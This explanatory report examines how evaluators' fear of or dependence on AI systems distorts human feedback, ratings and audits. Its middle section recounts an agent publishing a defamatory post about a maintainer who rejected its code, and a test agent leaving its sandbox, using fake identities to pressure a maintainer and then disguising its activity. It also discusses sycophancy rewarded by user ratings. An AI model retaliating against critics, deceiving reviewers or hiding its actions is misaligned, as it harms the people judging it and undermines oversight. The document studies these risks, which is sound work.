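# Distorted Human Feedback When Evaluators Fear or Depend on an AI System

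## How human feedback on AI works and how pressure distorts it

Human feedback on an AI system means the judgements that developers and regulators collect from people to train the system and to decide whether to release or restrict it. These people, called evaluators, include crowd workers who compare two answers, users who press a thumbs-down button, specialists who search for dangerous behaviour, employees who report an accident, and outside auditors. Developers need evaluators because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good or an action safe.

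Evaluators are under pressure when an unfavourable judgement could harm them, or a favourable one could benefit them, for reasons unrelated to the system's quality. For example, a tester might lose a contract, or a user might lose a companion. Very few studies directly measure this pressure on people who evaluate AI. The best-developed theory of this kind of pressure comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who wanted to explain why revolutions are so unexpected.

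### The decisions that feedback feeds

Ratings are scores or comparisons of a model's outputs. They influence how the developer trains a model and whether it launches the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes workers engaged through data-work platforms who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The training data for the later Sonnet 5.5 may also include users' feedback and bug reports (Anthropic, 2026).

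According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used feedback from users both to train an April 2025 update of its model GPT-4o and to decide whether to launch it. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the training signals, then tried the update on a small number of users. They liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

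Red-teaming is the deliberate search for harmful or unsafe behaviour. Developers use the findings to decide which safeguards to repair and to help judge whether a model is safe enough to release. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI had human experts and external testers look for gaps. When someone reports a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards), the company reproduces it, adds a mitigation and tests again. Anthropic uses expert red-teaming by third parties as part of the evidence for its risk assessments, and a designated officer makes the final determination on those assessments.

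Incident reports describe something that went wrong in testing or use, and they lead to fixes and new estimates of risk. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low because of recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing. Alignment risk is the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend.

Audit verdicts are the conclusions of outside reviewers. Developers cite them to support a release, and regulators can use them to permit or block one. For example, Anthropic notes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the findings of external testing by the evaluation group METR were consistent with its own assessment. An audit may rest on the judgement of a handful of people, while a training run draws on the ratings of thousands, so the two take different amounts of pressure to distort.

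### How ratings train a model

The standard technique for training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer usually starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good sample answers, then takes three steps.

1. Comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer.
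2. Reward model. The developer trains a second model to predict such choices. It gives every answer a score, fitted so that a wider gap between two scores means a more likely preference for the higher one.
3. Optimisation. The developer adjusts the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point, since it might otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

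The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward model. A distortion in one round can therefore shape the answers that raters see in the next. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't remove any false ones. Others replace the human rater with an AI judge, which doesn't risk losing a contract but may pass its own biases on to the model.

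Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can infer what people want from what they do. They write the usual model of data collection as

*y* = *f*(*H*, *x*, *ε*)

where *y* is the feedback, *H* is a human whose desires are consistent, *x* is the output on show and *ε* is random noise. They add that this formula misdescribes real feedback in several ways. One omission matters especially here: it has no term for what the rater expects to happen after giving a low score. If that expectation moves the ratings, the reward model will fit it along with everything else, and optimisation will favour outputs that people are afraid to mark down.

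### Preference falsification

*Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) models people who, because of social pressure, publicly advocate a policy they would not support in a secret ballot. Kuran called this preference falsification, which his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as quoted by the economics website Econlib, defines as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". A tester who files a favourable report against his own opinion is falsifying his preference. Filing no report is self-censorship, which does not count as falsification. Kuran uses a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misstating what one knows. A false verdict on an AI system will often involve both kinds of falsification, because verdicts also contain claims of fact, such as whether a safeguard held.

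The theory matters to anyone who collects opinions, because people who misrepresent their views can mislead even well-informed observers. Kuran (1989) recalls in *Sparks and prairie fires* that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell. Many Iranians had hidden their opposition to the Shah while the opposition movement looked weak.

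Kuran's book distinguishes three payoffs that a person weighs before speaking. The intrinsic payoff comes from the outcome, such as keeping a bad system off the market. The reputational payoff comes from how other people react to the statement, whatever its effect on the outcome. The expressive payoff comes from having spoken honestly. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates them on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone whose real position is 30, and whose reputation would gain most from saying 70, may declare either number but will more likely choose one in between. So on a rating scale, falsification may appear only as a score that is somewhat too generous.

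#### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer holds the deciding vote on a small panel and has found a serious fault in an AI system. She values an honest rejection at 10, with 8 for stopping the system and 2 for saying what she thinks. Retaliation, perhaps the loss of future work, would be a loss of 200. If she thinks the chance of retaliation is 3%, her expected loss is 0.03 × 200 = 6, which is less than 10, so she rejects the system. At 6%, the expected loss is 12, so she approves it. She breaks even at 10 ÷ 200, or 5%.

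The system and her opinion of it are the same in both cases. A small change in her private estimate of a probability reverses the verdict, and whoever reads the verdict cannot see that change. The calculation also assumes that she cares only about the average outcome. A reviewer who could not survive a loss of 200 would give in before the chance reached 5%.

If a rater with the same values is one among thousands, and a single rating has one chance in a thousand of changing the outcome, the intrinsic payoff shrinks from 8 to 0.008. Honesty is then worth about 2 to this rater, and the break-even chance of retaliation falls to about 1%.

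| Chance of retaliation | Expected cost | Reviewer with the deciding vote | One rater among thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3% | 6 | Rejects | Approves |
| 6% | 12 | Approves | Approves |

Kuran goes further and leaves the outcome out of his 1989 formula because he considers one person's influence on it "negligible". The formula then weighs only reputation against integrity. Econlib's *Public Choice* makes a similar point about elections, where one vote decides the result only if all the others split evenly. A rating shifts a reward model slightly instead of deciding a count, but an ordinary rater has just as little reason to expect that one honest score will matter.

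The comparison needs qualifying because raters in a crowd may also be harder to identify, so the chance of retaliation falls along with their influence, unless the platform stores every rating under a worker's account. The expressive payoff is also uncertain. Rasmusen objects that many people do not care at all about expressing themselves. For such a rater, the only payoff left is the 0.008, which a one-in-25,000 chance of retaliation would cancel. He also observes that people in small groups may exaggerate their views because they hope to sway the decision. A panel member might therefore overstate a fault to get it fixed, which would make the system look worse than it is.

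#### Which criticisms disappear first

In Kuran's model, the further a person's words are from his thoughts, the more he compromises his integrity. The Shah's most convinced supporters stayed with him longest, at great risk to themselves, because pretending to oppose him would have compromised their integrity most. For AI feedback, this suggests that light pressure suppresses mild reservations but not strong objections. Losing mild reservations matters because the testers' remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off was one, and it turned out to be right.

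Reputational pressure also depends on what other people say in public. In *Living a Lie*, Duffy and Lafky (2018) tested this in a laboratory game. Each player had a private type, X or Y, and publicly chose X or Y. The game paid each player a set rate multiplied by the share of players who made the same choice, and the rate was higher when the choice matched the player's type. In one version with twelve players, the rate was 9 for an honest choice and 3 for a dishonest one. A lone Y who chose honestly would earn 9 × 1/12, or 0.75, but would earn 3 by joining the eleven others in choosing X. Once four players were of type Y and all chose Y, each would earn 3, and one who switched back to X would earn only 2.25.

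All players began as X and turned into Y over time. Larger rewards for conformity led players to falsify their preferences more and delayed the switch to the new majority view, although a majority seldom stayed stuck with the old choice. The game used money in place of social approval and punished nobody, so its results support the direction of Kuran's prediction but don't show how large the effect would be among evaluators of AI. The results also apply better to review boards and test teams, whose members hear one another's verdicts, than to raters who work alone.

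### Honest error, falsified judgement and sincere attachment

Three people might give a thumbs-up to the same dangerous medical advice for different reasons. One is tired and misses the mistake. Another sees it but fears losing her contract. The third has consulted the assistant every day for a year and believes the advice is right. The developer receives three identical records, even though the reasons behind them call for different remedies.

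| | Private opinion | Reported opinion | What may correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Mistaken | The same | More time, clearer tasks, better-informed raters |
| Falsified judgement | Critical | Favourable | Secrecy, or protection from retaliation |
| Sincere judgement shaped by dependence | Favourable, out of need or attachment | The same | Evaluators who do not depend on the system |

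When evaluators falsify their judgements under pressure to approve, they bias the ratings in the system's favour, and collecting more ratings under the same pressure does not correct this. Honest errors can also be biased, so a surplus of favourable ratings does not prove that evaluators were afraid. Casper and colleagues report that mistakes can be correlated across raters, and that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can raise their ratings. They also cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

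Sincere approval can be just as misleading. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, and mentions no user who was afraid to complain. Dependence, unlike simply liking an agreeable answer, means that the evaluator relies on the system or its developer and would lose something by giving a bad verdict. It can distort feedback in two ways. A user may know that a companion system is harmful and praise it anyway to keep it, which is falsification, or may stop seeing the harm.

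Pretended approval can also become sincere. Kuran argues in his 1995 book that when people hide their objections, others no longer hear them and may come to approve sincerely. In the same way, a test team that has softened its reports for years may train new members who believe the softened assessments are accurate.

### Whom the evaluator fears or needs

Pressure can come from the AI system, its developer or the evaluator's employer, and it can change a verdict even when the evaluator's fear is unfounded. A user may fear that an assistant with access to his messages will treat him worse after a complaint, or may depend on it for company. An outside tester may need the developer's permission to study the next model. An office worker may hesitate to criticise a tool that her manager chose.

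Several of these parties can influence a single rating. Anthropic engages crowd workers through data-work platforms, so a worker may worry about the platform that assigns the tasks, and the platform may worry about the developer that pays for them. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its early RLHF work, selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgements. A rater who knew or guessed this would have had reason to predict the researchers' opinion instead of giving her own.

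Anonymity helps only if it hides the evaluator from the party she fears. Removing names before the ratings reach the developer does not protect a worker from a platform that keeps the originals, or a user from an assistant that stores her complaint in its memory. When the feared party cannot trace a judgement, Kuran's argument for the secret ballot applies, which is that secrecy prevents a policy with few private supporters from receiving strong public support.

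Secrecy doesn't change the scores of evaluators who are sincerely attached to an AI system. Kuran defines a private preference as the one a person would express in a secret ballot, and a devoted user would give the same high score there. Secrecy also doesn't help evaluators who fear the outcome of the evaluation. For example, doctors at a clinic that runs on an AI system might expect to lose it after a bad verdict, whether or not anyone learns how they voted.

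## Checking whether evaluators have reason to fear the AI system

An AI system can retaliate against an evaluator for a bad verdict only if it can identify the evaluator and do something that person would mind. A crowd worker who compares two anonymous answers has little to fear from the model that wrote them, because the model never receives her name and cannot act outside the conversation. Evaluators have more reason to fear agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools such as a web browser or an email account, often with nobody watching each step.

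Checking whether evaluators have reason to fear an AI system starts with what the system can do. An agent that can publish can damage a critic's reputation, and one that can send messages can write to her, her colleagues or her employer. If it keeps memory between sessions, it can connect her complaint in March with her request in June. It can also do this through a web search if her name is public. A system with a role in the critic's work may be the most worrying, because software that assigns tasks, ranks job applicants or drafts appraisals could harm her without doing anything that looks unusual.

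It is harder to establish whether a system would use these abilities against a critic. The best evidence comes from two incidents in 2026, each involving a maintainer, a programmer who decides which proposed changes enter an open-source project. Both maintainers were judging code that an agent had submitted, not evaluating a model for its developer, and their refusal was an obstacle to the agent completing its task.

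### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, proposed a minor speed improvement to the library (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal as a matter of routine, because matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners to practice on.

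The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of what followed. The agent looked through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information and published a blog post that named him. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI and of defending his "little fiefdom" out of insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology and kept proposing changes to other projects.

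The attack swayed some readers. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then published, and had to withdraw, a story that quoted him using words an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh also wondered whether an AI system screening his next job application would find the post and call him a hypocrite. These are losses in what Kuran calls the reputational payoff, and Shambaugh faced them after applying a written rule. The maintainers never accepted the code, and after further discussion they decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having anyway.

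Early reports treated the agent as acting alone. For instance, The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* called it "fully autonomous" based on Shambaugh's first post. Later that month, the person who ran the agent anonymously described the project as a "social experiment" in a statement that Shambaugh published.

The operator had set up the agent with OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer, and switched it between models from several companies. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. The operator supervised it only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After the complaints came in, the operator told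 the agent to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and had instructions not to stand down when it was right, not to let humans intimidate it, and not to be offensive. The agent could edit this file, and the operator does not know when the line about not standing down was added.

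If the operator's statement is true, the agent acted alone only in the sense that nobody asked for that particular post. A person had still given it a blog, told it to answer critics without checking first, and failed to stop it. The statement is also hard to verify, because the operator is anonymous, has a motive to play down their part and released no activity logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The timing supports the first explanation, because the proposal, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is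 more sceptical of such agents in general, and notes that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from humans.

The harm to Shambaugh was the same under any of these explanations. Which one is correct matters to an organisation that wants to protect its own reviewers, because a test of the underlying model might have missed a risk that came partly from one person's settings and neglect.

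### Fake identities in a UK government test

Shambaugh came under attack after giving his verdict, but in July 2026 an agent pressured a maintainer who had not yet decided. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems.

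One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went outside the simulation and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. After being challenged publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's replies to the maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair". Fake supporters can make an objector feel outnumbered and unreasonable, even without a threat. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

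AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The counts include every kind of action outside the test's limits, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the figures don't measure how often an agent will pressure a reviewer.

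AISI acknowledges that its test design also made the behaviour more likely. To measure the models' full capabilities, the institute had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public cannot get the models in that form. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI could not establish when, if at all, the agent treated the people it contacted as real, and it warns against generalising from a few events under such specific conditions. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this incident and similar ones at AI companies was that nobody was monitoring the tests.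 AISI has since stopped allowing open internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined whether the agent would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. They replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. This did not reliably stop Mythos 5. When the investigators asked the model directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task with the same information, it continued the attack. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently showed the same mismatch.

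An organisation therefore learns little by asking a model whether it would retaliate against a critic. It can learn more by having a fictional reviewer reject the agent's work in a sealed environment and watching what the agent does next. Good behaviour in such a trial is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because the model may have realised it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these replays for that reason. They suspect that Claude Opus 5.5, the one model without the mismatch, did well partly because its reasoning showed more awareness of a possible test. The organisation can verify a system's access more easily than its intentions, and an agent that cannot send messages to outsiders cannot pressure them.

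The system's memory needs the same practical check. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. So a system with no built-in memory can still pass on information about a critic if it can write somewhere its successors will read.

### Attempts at pressure, not distorted verdicts

In both cases an agent tried to pressure a maintainer, and neither maintainer changed the verdict. Shambaugh believes that an attack like the one on him "would be effective *today* against the right person", which is plausible but still a prediction. He had advantages that many evaluators lack, including a written policy to cite and fellow maintainers who agreed that the code was not worth having. As a volunteer, he also had no wage from the project to lose.

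Cases where the pressure worked would be harder to find, because a maintainer who gave in would leave behind an ordinary approval and have little reason to write about it. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none, though it is no reason to assume there are many.

### How many ordinary users seem afraid

Most people who judge AI systems are chatbot users, and few of them have ever obstructed an agent. The most widely quoted figure on their fears comes from a December 2024 poll by the publisher Future, in which 12% said they were polite to AI because of a possible robot uprising. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* and the summary at the top of TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* both describe this group as 12% of respondents, but TechRadar's detailed results show that it was 12% of AI users, who made up about half the sample.

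| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| People in the poll | 510 | 518 |
| Share who use AI | 51% | 45% |
| AI users who say they are polite to it | 67% | 71% |
| Polite users who cite an uprising | 18% | 17% |
| The same people as a share of AI users | 12% | 12% |
| The same people as a share of everyone in the poll | 6% | 5% |

The last two rows are calculated by multiplying the ones above. The headline is based on roughly 60 people out of 1,028, and some of them were probably joking, since Tom's Guide calls the fear "tongue-in-cheek". The answer options may also have inflated the number. In TechRadar's breakdown, every polite user either thought politeness was nice or the right thing to do, or cited the uprising, so people who say please out of habit or to get better answers apparently had no suitable option. Someone who half-seriously fears robots in the distant future also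 may not expect a thumbs-down today to cause them any trouble.

Records of what people type suggest even less fear. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. An AI classifier labelled the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of them, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%, or about 1,000 conversations. Deferential meant excessively polite, apologetic or hedging in a way that lowered the user's own authority, as in "I'm sorry to ask, but could you possibly". About half of the conversations hit some difficulty, and in 79% of those the user took active steps to fix it, such as correcting the model or supplying missing material.

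The two sources differ on politeness in general. About two-thirds of AI users in the poll said they were polite to AI, while the classifier found politeness in 6% of conversations. People may overstate their manners, and the poll also covered smart speakers, to which they may speak differently. The classifier could also be wrong, because the researchers tuned its instructions on small samples of public chatbot conversations and, for privacy reasons, could not check its labels against the Claude.ai conversations. More importantly, the data leave out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, products in which the model acts on the user's behalf. People have little reason to be deferential in a chat window that can do little to them, so we can't infer from their bluntness there how they would treat an agent with access to their email.

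Neither source measures whether fear changes ratings. The poll covered manners, and Shao and colleagues recorded tone but no scores. A curt user can still hesitate to file a complaint, and a user who always says please can still rate honestly. Experiments in which people score a computer's performance address the question more directly than counts of polite words.

### Signs that fear is plausible

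Evaluators have reason to fear the system itself when the first sign below is present along with at least one of the next three. The remaining signs make it more likely that the system will act against a critic, or that evaluators will expect it to.

- The system can learn who gave a verdict, from its own memory, from a log it can read or from a public page.
- It can publish, send messages or open accounts without a person approving each step.
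- It keeps information about people between sessions, or can leave notes where later sessions will find them.
- It helps to decide the evaluator's tasks, pay, access or job prospects.
- It cannot complete its task unless the evaluator says yes.
- Its instructions tell it to persist or push back, and none tell it to accept a refusal.
- Nobody watches it while it runs, or evaluators do not know whom to call to have it stopped.
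- Evaluators say in confidence that they expect trouble after a bad verdict, even if the system could not cause any.

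## Checking whether users depend on the AI system they rate

A user with nothing to fear from an AI system may still rate it too highly, often without lying, because she relies on it. This kind of reliance is fairly common. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

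### How reliance changes a rating

The most obvious influence is fear of losing the system, which can lead a user to praise answers she thinks are poor and can also change what she sincerely feels.

Kirk and colleagues observed this in a four-week trial in which each participant talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A more relationship-seeking model joked, described feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

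Their scores did not follow their attachment. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings were almost the same for both kinds throughout. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. So a user's score for a system does not measure her demand to keep it, which can rise while the score falls. However, the researchers assigned the models, and people who have chosen a companion and kept it for a year may behave differently.

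People learn which prompts suit a model and build their work around its quirks, so a replacement may score badly at first because it is unfamiliar. In the trial, participants warmed to the reserved models by about 0.2 points per session. A comparison made in the first week after a switch therefore partly measures the difficulty of switching.

Long reliance may also erode the skill a user needs to judge the system. Someone who has not written her own letters for a year might no longer notice that the assistant's letters are vague. The evidence for this is thin. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) discuss lost skills only briefly and argue that losing one is not always harmful. Their example is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She can still rate the GPS fairly, because she can see whether she has arrived. A user who has handed over her judgement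 of right and wrong in a relationship has no similar way to check the assistant's answers.

Finally, reliance can leave a user with nothing to compare the system to. Sharma and colleagues found that in about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance on the AI, the user's other support had collapsed because friends, family or therapists were absent, estranged or rejected. The AI may contribute to this loss of support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect its title describes, based on five studies with 3,075 participants. One study randomly assigned people to receive repeated advice from a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to receive none. Users could therefore prefer a flattering system to human company partly because the system has made human company less appealing.

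### What 1.5 million conversations show about ratings

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, published the largest study of these patterns in January 2026. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so they measured disempowerment potential, a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks whether her partner is manipulative. The AI might distort her view of reality by agreeing without question, or displace her values by telling her to put self-protection above communication. It might also write a confrontational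 message that she sends unchanged and later regrets.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as ordinary coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from none to severe for each kind of distortion. It also graded four conditions that might make distortion more likely: attachment, reliance, vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority. On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of human grades. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate grade from the model and a mild one from a human would count as agreement.

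| What the model graded | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
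| Attachment | The user does not know who she is without the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

These averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Disempowerment potential was also more common where attachment or reliance was stronger. Dependence is therefore a much greater concern when collecting ratings of relationship advice than when collecting ratings of code.

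To learn how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate dataset of 563,612 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of positive ratings than this baseline. The difference could be at most about 20 percentage points because the baseline was so high. But if users had noticed the distortion and disliked it, these conversations should have scored below average.

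Part of the advantage may come from timing. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common among the rated interactions from about June 2025, when ratings overall were also higher. About 74% of ratings were positive in the last three months of 2024, compared with about 83% from June 2025 onwards. The researchers used a single baseline for the whole period, so timing alone could account for up to three points. They also could not see how the same users would have rated a different answer.

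Experiments suggest the same, however. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone, and that people clearly preferred it anyway.

Anthropic cautions that people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and that they tend to rate especially good or bad conversations. Most users also give ratings before they know how the advice will turn out. When a transcript showed that a user had acted against her own values or judgement, the share of thumbs-up fell below the baseline. This was partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified such cases by looking for expressions of regret. Among users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it, the share stayed above the baseline. Collecting ratings after the consequences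 are known may therefore correct the ratings of people who regret an action, but not of those who still believe something false.

The study compared ratings by kind of distortion, not by how much the user depended on Claude. It therefore provides only indirect evidence that dependence inflates ratings, based on the link between reliance and distortion.

### How users brought GPT-4o back

The clearest case of dependent users changing a developer's decision is that of GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days.

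Complaints began almost immediately. Some users had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the removal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would return, though only paying users got it back. He also said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their workflows had been a mistake.

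OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company said this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because these improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this was about 100,000 people.

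The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how much people wanted GPT-4o. It is a share of all users, but only paying users could still choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Choosing GPT-4o also took an extra step, because newer models were the default. And from September 2025, as Wu recounts, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model regardless of what the user had selected. Still, even 2% would be a small minority of subscribers, and a company has limited resources for maintaining old models.

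OpenAI had also treated the attachment as a problem, listing a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Within days of launching GPT-5, it brought GPT-4o back for people who said they relied on it.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both, so about a third of the posts did at least one.

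These percentages are shares of posts rather than users, and only 381 accounts wrote the posts, averaging almost four each. All the posts were in English. The hashtag attracted people who wanted the model back, while anyone who liked GPT-5 or suffered in private had no reason to use it. Lai also warns that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for a public audience.

Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts by topic and by the reasons they gave. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Among all posts clear enough to classify, only about 2% were mainly about finding an alternative. The longer period and wider range of languages make the pattern more credible, but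 these posts also came from people who had joined a campaign.

### Whether preferences formed by reliance should count

Many of the campaigners believed they were the best judges of what was good for them. One told OpenAI that being able to pick whom to talk to was "a basic right that you took away". Lai found that 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not reliably more likely to use the language of grief, which suggests that the campaigners' objection did not come from attachment alone.

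There are good reasons to believe users who depend on the AI system they rate. They know what the system does for them, while an outsider sees only transcripts or scores. Relying on something also doesn't make a person unfit to judge it, and someone who relies on a wheelchair is usually the best person to ask about its faults. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated or neurodivergent users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. Sharma and colleagues accept part of this view. They argue that people must discover their own values, that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings they found could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

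The opposing argument is that a system may create the preference by which people then judge it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points compared with a reserved one. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. A developer that trained on these users' ratings would be rewarding the model for a desire the model had helped produce. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Users can correctly notice that a model has become worse for them but misidentify the reason.

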